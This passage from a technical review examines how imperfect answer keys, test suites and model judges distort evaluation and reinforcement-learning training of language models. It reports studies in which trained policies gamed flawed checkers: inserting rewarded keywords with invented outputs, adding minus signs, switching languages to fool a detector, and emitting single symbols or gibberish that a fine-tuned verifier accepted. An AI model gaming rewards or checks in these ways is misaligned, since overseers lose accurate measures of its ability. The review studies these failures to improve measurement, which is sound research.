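- 4 reasoned correctly but skipped steps.
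- 4 had the right approach with a minor mistake.
- 4 used a wrong method.
- 2 were false positives on problems that required reading a diagram from its drawing code.

They estimated the unsound share at about 30%, but the figure depends on which groups count as unsound. Counting only the last two groups gives 24%, adding the minor mistakes gives 40%, and adding the skipped steps as well gives 56%.

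Readers who check the reasoning also make mistakes. One solution in the skipped-steps group replaces arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5 with arcsin 0.9, which is false. It makes a matching error in a second expression, and the two errors cancel when it multiplies the results, so its answer of 9/100 is right. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the reasoning in this group as correct.

Later studies differ in what they count as faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives*, annotators marked a solution as unsound if it omitted essential steps, but could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. Annotators for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) recorded any false statement as an error, even an irrelevant one or one that the solution later repaired, but did not count omitted derivations. The same set of solutions could produce quite different rates of faulty reasoning in the two studies.

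*Examining False Positives* also shows that unsound answers can distort comparisons between policies. On AIME problems, with a reward model choosing the best of 256 responses, Llama 3.1 70B had a higher share of unsound answers than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialised model with about a fiftieth of its parameters. The larger model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Grading by answer key alone would therefore overstate the larger model's performance relative to the smaller one.

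### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 when its final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. They then collected four responses to each of 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which a flawed solution can reach a right answer, and four human annotators checked every response and revised the list.

| Type of flaw | Cases | Example |
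|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for every n |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused steps that do not lead to it |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral |
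| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x |

A teacher might take off one mark for a neglected precondition or a sign error that doesn't affect the answer, and these make up 49 of the 131 cases. A miracle step is more serious because it leaves no reasoning to grade.

Human annotators labeled 859 responses with right answers, some from the model with the answer-key reward and some from a version that Mang and colleagues trained to satisfy a scoring rubric for each problem. They judged 14% of the responses unsound on MATH, 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC 2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The AMC is easier than the AIME, so difficulty alone does not explain the order. For the model with the answer-key reward, the rate over all four benchmarks was 38% (152 of 403).

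To see whether stronger models have the same problem, Mang and colleagues assembled a challenge set of 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. Four leading models of 2025 each answered every question once, and people read the responses.

| Model | Right answers out of 32 | Unsound among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
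| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These percentages do not estimate how often the models produce unsound solutions in general, because the selection favours questions that are easy to get right for bad reasons. One such question asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. Claude Sonnet 4 found one pair by trial and error, tried a few others without success, and concluded, correctly, that there was only one. The o4-mini figure may also be too high, because its solutions were so short that the annotators could not always tell whether it had left a step out of the written solution or had not done it at all.

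### Language models as readers

Reading solutions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Examining False Positives* tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o on 453 human-labelled solutions, and none detected unsound solutions well.

Mang and colleagues had better results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they prompted with descriptions of their six types of flaw. It agreed with people on 88% of the 859 responses. Its precision in identifying sound solutions was 98.1%, and its recall was 83.2%. They conclude from these figures that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations, but 93 (24%) of the 388 solutions it flagged as unsound were sound according to people. It missed only 9 of the 304 that people judged unsound. By its labels, 45% of the responses were unsound, compared with 35% by the human labels.

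Other judges err in the opposite direction, accepting solutions with faulty reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted errors in 720 solutions and asked three models whether to accept each one. Errors in the reasoning that left the final answer correct barely changed the acceptance rate. Changing only the final number to a wrong one cut acceptance to 18% for V4-Flash and 34% for Qwen3.6. When the wrong value ran through the whole solution, which makes the reasoning worse, acceptance rose to 25% and 54%. These judges responded mainly to the final answer and to whether the text agreed with it, so they would fail to catch most of the flawed solutions that an answer key wrongly accepts.

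Planted errors may differ from the ones that models make on their own, and the three judges may have had less specific instructions than Gemini. Whatever the cause, a study that uses a model as its reader needs human labels to show which way that model errs.

### What happens as more samples are drawn

A right answer becomes weaker evidence of a sound solution as a model is sampled more times. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that Minerva's score of 84.5% on MATH with 256 samples would be at least 68% without the unsound solutions. They call this a lower bound because they took the 30% rate of unsound solutions found among right answers that appeared only once and applied it to all the problems that majority voting missed.

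Mang and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each AIME 2024 problem from their model with the answer-key reward. For 26.7% of the problems, at least one response had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted (the verified pass@1024). Without the check on reasoning, the pass rate was 31.2 points higher, or about 58%. Uniform random guessing would do slightly better, since 1,024 guesses at an integer from 0 to 999 include the right one with probability 64%. With that many samples, a pass on the answer key is almost no evidence that a model can solve an AIME problem. The true verified rate was probably somewhat above 26.7%, because Gemini flags too many solutions.

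This effect affects best-of-N less than pass@N, because an unsound solution counts in best-of-N only if the reward model picks it. *Examining False Positives* compared the two on AIME problems. Graded by the answer key, pass@N was far higher than best-of-N, which suggested that the reward model was missing many correct solutions. The difference was much smaller when people graded the solutions, because many of those the reward model had not picked reached the right answer by unsound reasoning.

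### Recalled answers

A model can also reach a right answer by remembering it. Mang and colleagues looked for this by asking their model to answer each problem without reasoning and collecting its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time.

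The share was 83% for problems where the model had taken a miracle step and 63% for problems with other kinds of flaw. Mang and colleagues conclude that the model often has the answer before it starts, and jumps to it when the derivation fails. They think memorisation probably contributes, but describe the link as correlational. The comparison is also small, since they counted only 21 miracle steps.

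Some of their data look more like informed guessing than recall. One AIME problem, whose answer is 809, asks how many integers up to 2024 have a certain property. The candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three-quarters of 2024, as well as 807, 808 and 810. A model that guesses simple fractions of 2024 would come close to 809 without having seen the answer.

Evidence of memorisation is more direct for other models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and checked whether they could write the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60%, and for 39.2% when given the first 40%. It answered 63.8% of the problems correctly when given the first 80%, although some of the missing endings may have been easy to infer.

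Not every model shows signs of recalling answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched Minerva's mathematical training pages for the 100 MATH problems it had solved most confidently and found none of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems it had solved, and its accuracy was not clearly higher on the originals.

When a benchmark is contaminated, the key still grades recalled answers correctly, but a policy that remembers the answers makes fewer errors than it would on new problems, which lowers ê. A reward model built from a contaminated language model might also recognise wrong answers from memory without following the reasoning. Suppose 40% of the outputs it accepts come from problems it remembers and 5% of those are wrong, while 20% of the others are wrong. The measured rate would be 14%, compared with 20% on new problems.

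Extending this result to reward models is conjecture, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested models that write solutions rather than reward models. Researchers could check it by rerunning an exploitation study on problems published after the models were trained, or on old problems with new numbers and recomputed answers.

### Filtering out problems that are easy to guess

One way to reduce lucky answers is to remove problems that are easy to guess. Big-Math, the collection used in two of the checker audits described earlier, excludes multiple-choice, yes-or-no and true-or-false questions, but keeps some of the multiple-choice questions in a rewritten form that requires the solver to produce the answer. The collection is intended for reinforcement learning, where a lucky answer earns a reward, but the same exclusions make equal sense for a benchmark.

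Removing whole formats still leaves open questions with obvious answers. To catch these when training its Kimi k1.5 model in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI asked a model to answer each question without reasoning and dropped the question if any of eight attempts was right. As the table of odds shows, random guessing alone would eliminate nearly all yes-or-no questions and 90% of four-option ones, but fewer than 1% of AIME problems.

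The test also removes some questions whose answers the model remembers, since recall needs no reasoning. It is less effective at removing questions that the model rarely guesses correctly. A question that the model guesses correctly 8.3% of the time has an even chance of surviving. At 1%, the question has a 92% chance of surviving, and 256 samples have a 92% chance of including a lucky answer. A study that samples hundreds of responses per problem therefore needs a stricter test than a study that samples eight.

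Stricter tests also discard easy problems that a strong model can solve without writing out its reasoning, so the remaining set is harder, and w rises as correct outputs become rarer. Mang and colleagues' probe would be far too strict as a filter, because with 64 candidates it would drop between a third and three-quarters of each benchmark. Filters of this kind do not address unsound solutions that reach an unguessable answer through errors that cancel.

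### Whether a lucky answer is an error

If the gold is meant to identify right answers, a lucky guess is a true positive, and none of the rates above describe errors in the gold. One good reason to choose this meaning is that two people will almost always agree on whether an answer is 222, while the share of the 25 Minerva responses counted as unsound ranges from 24% to 56% depending on who judges them. Another is that many users need only the number.

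The opposing argument is that a right answer is usually evidence of something else. Someone who uses a model for mathematics wants it to be right on the next problem as well, and counting cubes with logarithms will not be. The choice matters most for reward models that score the reasoning. Suppose two reward models judge the same 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are sound, 100 are right but unsound, and 500 have wrong answers. These figures are invented:

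| | Accepts sound | Accepts unsound | Accepts wrong answers | Exploitation rate by answer key | Exploitation rate if unsound counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 400 | 100 | 50 | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Reward model B | 400 | 10 | 50 | 10.9% | 13.0% |

Reward model B improves on A only by rejecting 90 unsound solutions. Those rejections count as mistakes under the answer key, and B's measured exploitation rate is higher than A's because B accepts fewer outputs.

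Reward models can mark down solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained one to score solutions from 0 to 10 against a rubric for each problem. Among solutions with right answers, 98.2% of those it scored 0 were unsound, compared with 17.6% of those it scored 10. All the zeros it gave to right answers would count as errors if the answer key were the standard.

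But a reward model can also be wrong to give a right answer a low score. Ye and colleagues had the language model Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.3% of those with right answers. They then used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to discard the lower-scoring half of the right answers. This removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. These figures imply that only about 35% of the discarded solutions were flawed, as were 18% of those kept. If Claude's judgements are reliable, most of the reward model's low scores on right answers were therefore mistakes in this case.

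When the answer checker supplies the training reward, the same ambiguity affects what the policy learns. Ye and colleagues approximate the expected reward as s + ε(1 − s), where s is the share of responses with sound reasoning and ε is the chance that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer. With s = 0.40 and ε = 0.05, the expected reward is 0.43. If the policy gets better at guessing and ε rises to 0.20, the expected reward rises to 0.52 even though s is unchanged.

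Researchers can state whether a correct response needs only a right final answer or also sound reasoning, and choose a reference standard to match. An answer key is enough for a reward model that predicts whether the final answer is right. For a reward model that scores reasoning, researchers need to read samples of both the accepted and the rejected responses with right final answers, or use problems that require a formal proof, where a program checks every step.

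## Training experiments with planted and naturally occurring errors

The experiments below train a policy on rewards from the imperfect checker and use a better check, kept out of training, to measure what the policy learns. They test whether the policy drifts towards outputs that the checker wrongly accepts, which would raise α.

### Random and systematic errors in a group-relative reward

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

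In a group of eight with two accepted responses, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If one of the accepted responses is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. If the checker accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Suppose a test suite accepts wrong programs at random, so that each has a 5% chance of passing on any attempt. Correct programs pass nearly every time, so over many groups they receive much more reward, and the occasional rewards for wrong programs average out.

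If the error is systematic, one wrong program in twenty always passes and the other nineteen never do. The average α is still 5%, but the program that always passes gets the same reward as a correct one. More sampling does not remove that reward, and the policy can raise α by writing the program more often.

### How much random error training tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the random case. Dividing Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, by the standard deviation of the reward, σ, gives the average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one, J/σ. If p is the share of responses that are wrong and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their model p changes at the rate:

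dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

The share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero when J is positive, however noisy the checker is. It stays constant when J is zero and grows when J is negative.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python tasks. They ran the tests, then randomly changed some verdicts before using them as the reward. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation tasks on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 training steps each.

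| J | α | β | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. The theory also predicts that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones, but these runs were too short to show this, and each noisy run ended below the clean one.

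At the same J of 0.3, false positives do more damage than false negatives. The formula accounts for this because σ depends on the share of responses the checker accepts. When 87% of responses are wrong, as at the start of these runs, J/σ is about 1.6 with β at 0.70 and about 0.7 with α at 0.70. The order reverses once more than half of the responses are correct, so false positives do the most damage on hard tasks, where most responses are wrong.

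Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with randomly reversed rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as showing that training tolerates error rates up to 15%. The study's abstract now gives an average validation reward within 1 percentage point of the clean run at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Plesner and colleagues add that their confidence intervals include larger losses and that the results do not establish a general threshold.

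Those figures apply when the error reverses the rewards of a whole group at once. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing only 10% of individual rewards in the same study caused a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that the two kinds of error affect groups of all-wrong responses differently. Reversing the whole group makes the checker accept every response, so the advantages stay at zero. Reversing individual rewards at a rate of 10% gives at least one wrong response a large positive advantage in 57% of all-wrong groups of eight.

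Tolerance for errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed every reward on 40% of its mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed. The Qwen result shows that errors can persist on particular questions without ruining training. No single strategy earned the reward on both the reversed questions and the rest, where correct answers were still rewarded.

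### Planted errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built checkers whose errors depend on the response. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer to these sums, so they could track both the reward and the true accuracy at every step. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four responses to each problem.

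The table gives the share of new problems that each trained model solved on one attempt. The untrained models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Error planted in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
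| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of the model's correct answers. The systematic false positives did much more harm. With the near-miss checker, α rose to almost 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every response earned the reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. OLMo ended up less likely to solve a problem in 16 attempts (70.4%) than before training (75.8%).

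The two keywords had different effects because the policies learned different behaviour along with each word. Responses that opened with "Certainly!" then did the sum properly. Responses with "python" contained Python-style code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −033.054.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. They computed each response's advantage under the exact checker, then averaged over the responses that contain the paid-for feature. A positive value means that the feature tends to appear in responses that are better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a checker that paid for a different three-token phrase. Four of those runs show the pattern:

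| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of untrained responses with it | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When the flawed checker rewarded a common phrase associated with wrong answers, training collapsed. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt's instructions and never answering. Rewarded phrases associated with right answers spread, and accuracy plateaued. "Let me verify" was rarer and associated with wrong answers, so the policy learned to solve the problems without it, and the flaw in the checker did no visible harm.

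The results also depended on how often "python" earned the reward. At 80%, learning was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word, and the learning curve was close to the clean one.

In another test, the checker accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version did, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo, so a lower initial α does not guarantee a better result. The one-sided reward probably pushed the policy to consistently over- or underestimate.

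The outcome also depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word had no effect. The near-miss reward, which had only stalled the base models, made this model worse at most tolerances. It could already produce nearly correct answers, and rewarding them did not push it to improve.

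Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives. A checker that rejected every response in English began with a β close to 1, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned to do the sums. OLMo learned to repeat English words, which confused the language detector. Both policies learned the task, but later and with unwanted side effects.

Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the accuracy lost to a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, α usually rose to 1 on the flawed checker, because the policies learned to combine the feature it rewarded with correct working.

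These errors are artificial, and sums are easier to check than programs, but the pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) planted similar flaws in harder tasks. In mathematics, their reward accepted any negative number, and some policies learned to keep their reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. In programming, the reward accepted any solution containing the keyword "else", and one small model stopped writing out its reasoning.

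Wang and colleagues continued training until the policy earned more reward than one trained without the flaw. Their runs therefore show that policies can learn to exploit such flaws, but not how often they would.

### Wrong programs that real tests reward

A planted keyword pays on every prompt, whereas a gap in a real test suite usually pays for one kind of mistake on one task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what such gaps do to training. (This single-author study is separate from the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.) The experiment used MBPP and compared two rewards:

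- **Original tests.** A program earns the reward if it passes the task's own tests, of which there are about three.
- **Extra tests.** A program earns the reward if it passes the MBPP+ tests that EvalPlus generated, about 105 per task. This version leaves out the original tests.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct the same way under each reward, on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with groups of eight programs and five random seeds per reward. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the trained models on 128 held-out MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval+ tasks. Zhang had fixed the main comparisons and their thresholds before collecting the data.

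The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. They scored 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75. The weak tests made the training curve look much better without measurably harming the policy.

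Training improved both sets of policies by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain, so the result rules out a large absolute loss more firmly than a large relative one.

### How many of the rewarded programs were wrong

During training on the original tests, 2,821 programs passed those tests but failed the extra ones. This section calls them disputed programs because the extra tests are also sometimes wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 using written rules for each task and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The 95% interval, adjusted for the clustering of programs by task, is 36.4% to 60.5%.

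In most of the other cases, the failure came from the extra tests or from time or memory limits, not from an error in the program. Some tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task rules out, or accepted only one of several reasonable output conventions.

The share depends on the classification rules, which Zhang revised several times. It was 68.84% under the first approved set and 59.91% under a later one. Before that, two attempts to check a small sample had failed. In one, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. Since each revision could only excuse more programs, the final figure is the least favourable to the claim that the tests reward real errors. The classification still relied on one person's judgement, with help from language models.

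Zhang describes the disputed programs as 8.82% of rewarded programs in one place and 8.82% of all programs in another. Only the second description fits the other figures. Policies trained on the extra tests passed those tests 50.42% of the time and the original tests 58.79% of the time, a difference of 8.37 points. Programs that passed both suites made up 49.97% of the output, so the disputed programs, which passed only the original tests, were 8.82% of all programs.

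That 8.82% of everything the policies wrote is about 15% of the programs the original tests rewarded. Multiplying by 0.4757 gives the share that was truly wrong, about 4.2% of everything the policies wrote (0.0882 × 0.4757) and about 7.1% of rewarded programs. The wrong-pass share, w, was therefore about 7%, or somewhat more if some wrong programs passed both suites.

These numbers may explain why the stronger tests helped so little. If the disputed programs not confirmed as wrong were correct, and the two suites were right wherever they agreed, the original tests had an α of about 9% and a β of 0, while the extra tests had an α of 0 and a β of about 8%. Youden's index is about 0.91 for both. If the errors had been random, Rad and colleagues' theory would predict almost equal learning from the two rewards.

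### Why the wrong passes did not grow

Disputed programs made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The share was flat in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and fell slightly in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct. It also did not grow in new 800-step runs with both models. The evidence is strong for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

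The same mistakes were common before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 tasks where disputed passes persisted. On 9 of them, among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit.

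The reward favoured wrong programs in some groups. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was disputed, and those programs received all the positive advantage. In groups with both disputed and sound programs, the two kinds received the same advantage, so the reward did not push the policy from one toward the other.

The policy also met each task only about three times, since the paper's counts imply 6,400 programs per run, or 800 groups spread over 250 tasks. A gap in the tests that earns reward on a single task has little chance to shape behaviour with so few visits, whereas Egashira and colleagues' keywords earned reward on all 64 problems in every step. Longer training on a small set of tasks might give a different result, as might a test suite whose gaps all reward the same behaviour.

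### Predicting the gaps before training

Zhang also tested whether an audit that takes little compute could locate the gaps before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would later have the most disputed rewards, with a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, where 1 is perfect agreement in order) of 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama.

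The audit flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the rest. About half of all disputed rewards came from 18 tasks, although in some of these the extra tests were at fault.

The audit misses gaps on tasks that the untrained model rarely passes, because it has few passing programs to examine. Programs written during training exposed gaps on 74 tasks that the audit had scored as clean. The audit also predicts where disputed rewards will occur but not how much harm they do. On the 47 held-out tasks where the original tests had a measurable gap, policies trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher with Qwen but 1.39 points lower with DeepSeek-Coder.

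### Stronger tests on repository tasks

The same kind of comparison gave a different result on larger tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B to fix issues in code repositories. They started with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it. A language model wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task, and on 5,351 tasks (30%) at least one wrong patch earned the full reward.

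Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for most of these tasks. The maintainers' fix still had to pass, and every added check had to follow from the issue or the project's established public behaviour. They then trained two agents on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests as the reward and one with the strengthened tests.

The agent trained on the strengthened tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the agent trained on the weaker tests at every step compared. It solved 59.1% of the problems after 200 steps, while the other agent's best score up to step 350 was 55.5%. The untrained model solved about 47%, so training on the weaker tests produced about 30% less improvement.

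Both agents stopped practising a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250, the agent trained on the original tests had retired 40.9% of its tasks, against 29.0% for the agent trained on strengthened tests. Liu and colleagues use the difference to estimate how much of the apparent mastery was false. Strengthened tests that reject correct patches could also explain some of the difference, but training on such tests would make the agent less likely to do better on new problems.

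Liu and colleagues' evidence is weaker than Zhang's in that most of their comparisons, by their own account, use a single random seed. Luck may therefore explain part of the gap, and leads at several checkpoints of the same run are not independent results. They scored both agents with SWE-bench Verified's own tests, which also accept some wrong patches. If the agent trained on weak tests writes more of these wrongly accepted patches, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

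### Why the two comparisons differ

The two studies disagree less when losses are measured as a fraction of the improvement from training. Zhang's interval includes losses of up to about a third of that improvement, which is close to the 30% in the Arctic-SWE runs. The results may therefore be consistent, because Zhang's policies may have improved too little for a proportional loss to be detected.

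The number of training steps explains little, because Zhang trained for 400 and 800 steps, while Liu and colleagues saw a gap by step 200. But steps differ in how many attempts they include. If the paired Arctic-SWE runs used the same batches as the paper's full-scale runs (16 tasks with eight attempts each), the agents had made 25,600 attempts by step 200, four times as many as in one of Zhang's 400-step runs.

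Model size could matter, since a stronger model may find more ways to exploit a weak test. Rajan's audit showed this for models told to cheat. But Zhang's models all had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and *Arctic-SWE* reports its paired comparison only for the 4-billion-parameter model, so neither study isolates the effect of size.

Task length is a more convincing reason. An MBPP program is a few lines long, and its typical errors involve edge cases specific to one function. A repository agent may take up to 100 turns, and weak tests can reward it for reading too little of the code, fixing only the reported example, or stopping early. Such habits carry over from task to task, as "python" did in the arithmetic experiment.

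The batch size supports this explanation. With 16 tasks per step, the agents would have seen at most 3,200 of the 4,889 available tasks by step 200. They would rarely have returned to a task, so they could not have learned the gap in a particular test suite, and retiring tasks too early would hardly have mattered yet. Whatever they had learned from the weak tests by then must have applied across tasks. Neither study tested this directly.

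The share of weak tasks also differed. Every task in the Arctic-SWE comparison had a known gap, compared with 31% of Zhang's training tasks. The strengthened repository tests probably rejected fewer correct solutions than MBPP+ did, because each added check had to follow from the issue or from public behaviour. Varying only the share of weak tasks, with the model and batches fixed, would show how much of the difference comes from that share.

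### What happens to α when the tests are only a yardstick

A reward model that shares the gold's errors can raise α even when the gold is used only for measurement. The planted-error experiments suggest that the risky errors are those that reward something the policy already produces and can use on many prompts, such as a numeric tolerance that accepts near misses. An exploit of a missing edge case in a single MBPP test suite is much less likely to spread.

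An α measured on the untrained policy may change during optimisation. In Zhang's runs, the disputed share barely changed, even when the tests supplied the reward. In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss runs, however, α was close to 1 after 50 steps. If e is 0.40 and β is 0, a rise in α from 0.05 to 0.90 would lower ê from 0.38 to 0.04.

Zhang's audit can help anticipate part of this. A researcher can draw 16 programs per prompt before optimisation, flag the prompts where the gold accepts programs that a stronger suite rejects, and report ê separately for flagged and unflagged prompts. The flags are least reliable on hard prompts, where w tends to be highest.

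Replacing a weak suite with a longer one can move ê further from e. With the error rates estimated above, the original MBPP tests understate e by about 9% of its value, and the extra tests overstate it by about 8% of the share of outputs that are correct. If e is 5%, the original tests would give an ê of about 4.5% and the extra tests about 13%. The original tests would be closer whenever e is below about 48%. These figures assume that the extra tests accept no wrong programs and that the error rates among the reward model's selections match those in Zhang's training runs.

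## Exploitation studies that depend on these checks

Published studies rarely report the exploitation rate e. Most report the gap between a reward and a second check, a fall in benchmark accuracy, or a ranking of two reward models. Gold errors at plausible rates can reverse a one-point gap but cannot explain a forty-point gap.

### Meaningless answers that earned a reward

Huang and colleagues audited answer checkers and also trained policies on them. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, with eight responses to each of 1,024 problems per step. The reward came from the two-stage check described earlier, in which Math-Verify ran first and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters could then overturn its rejections. The language model counts as a reward model because the policy learns to raise its score, but unlike most reward models, it also sees the reference answer.

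The second stage used an off-the-shelf reasoning model, and then the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 example judgements. On a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But in training, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier surged at around step 450, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. Most of the exploits were either a single character such as "{" or a long run of meaningless text.

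Huang and colleagues detected exploitation with an oracle, a second check that did not affect the reward. At each checkpoint, they drew 1,000 training problems and told GPT-4o to compare the policy's answers with the reference answers without solving the problems itself. The oracle therefore repeats any mistakes in the reference answers and accepts answers that match them by luck.

GPT-4o's errors on ordinary answers are too rare to explain the divergence. When the researchers repeated the experiment on general science questions, the gap between reward and oracle reached about 0.2. On a sample from the same dataset, GPT-4o's F1 score against human labels was 0.95. F1 combines precision and recall, so a score of 0.95 means GPT-4o rejected at most about 10% of correct answers. Even if every answer had been correct, those rejections would create a gap of only about 0.10. A constant error in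 the oracle would also have produced a gap in the runs with Math-Verify alone or with the verifier before fine-tuning, but in those runs the reward stayed close to the oracle.

The comparison with human labels covered ordinary answers, not the symbols and gibberish that appeared later. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which GPT-4o had an average false positive rate of 14.6% on single symbols and stock opening phrases. If GPT-4o accepted the policy's exploits at that rate, a measured gap of 0.20 would mean a true gap of about 0.23.

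The verifier and the oracle also share a source of labels. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the verifier only on judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. If the verifier learned a mistake from GPT-4o, a policy could exploit that mistake without creating any gap. Both problems make the measured gap too small. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case in creative writing, where policies trained against reasoning judges wrote text that also fooled the gold judge.

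A small gap in one run does not show that a verifier is safe. Huang and colleagues built wrong answers from 13 patterns, such as empty symbols and misleading prefixes, and recorded how often each verifier accepted them. The off-the-shelf verifier accepted 23.6% of the empty-symbol answers, yet the policy trained on it did not exploit this flaw. The researchers suggest their policy was too weak to do so.

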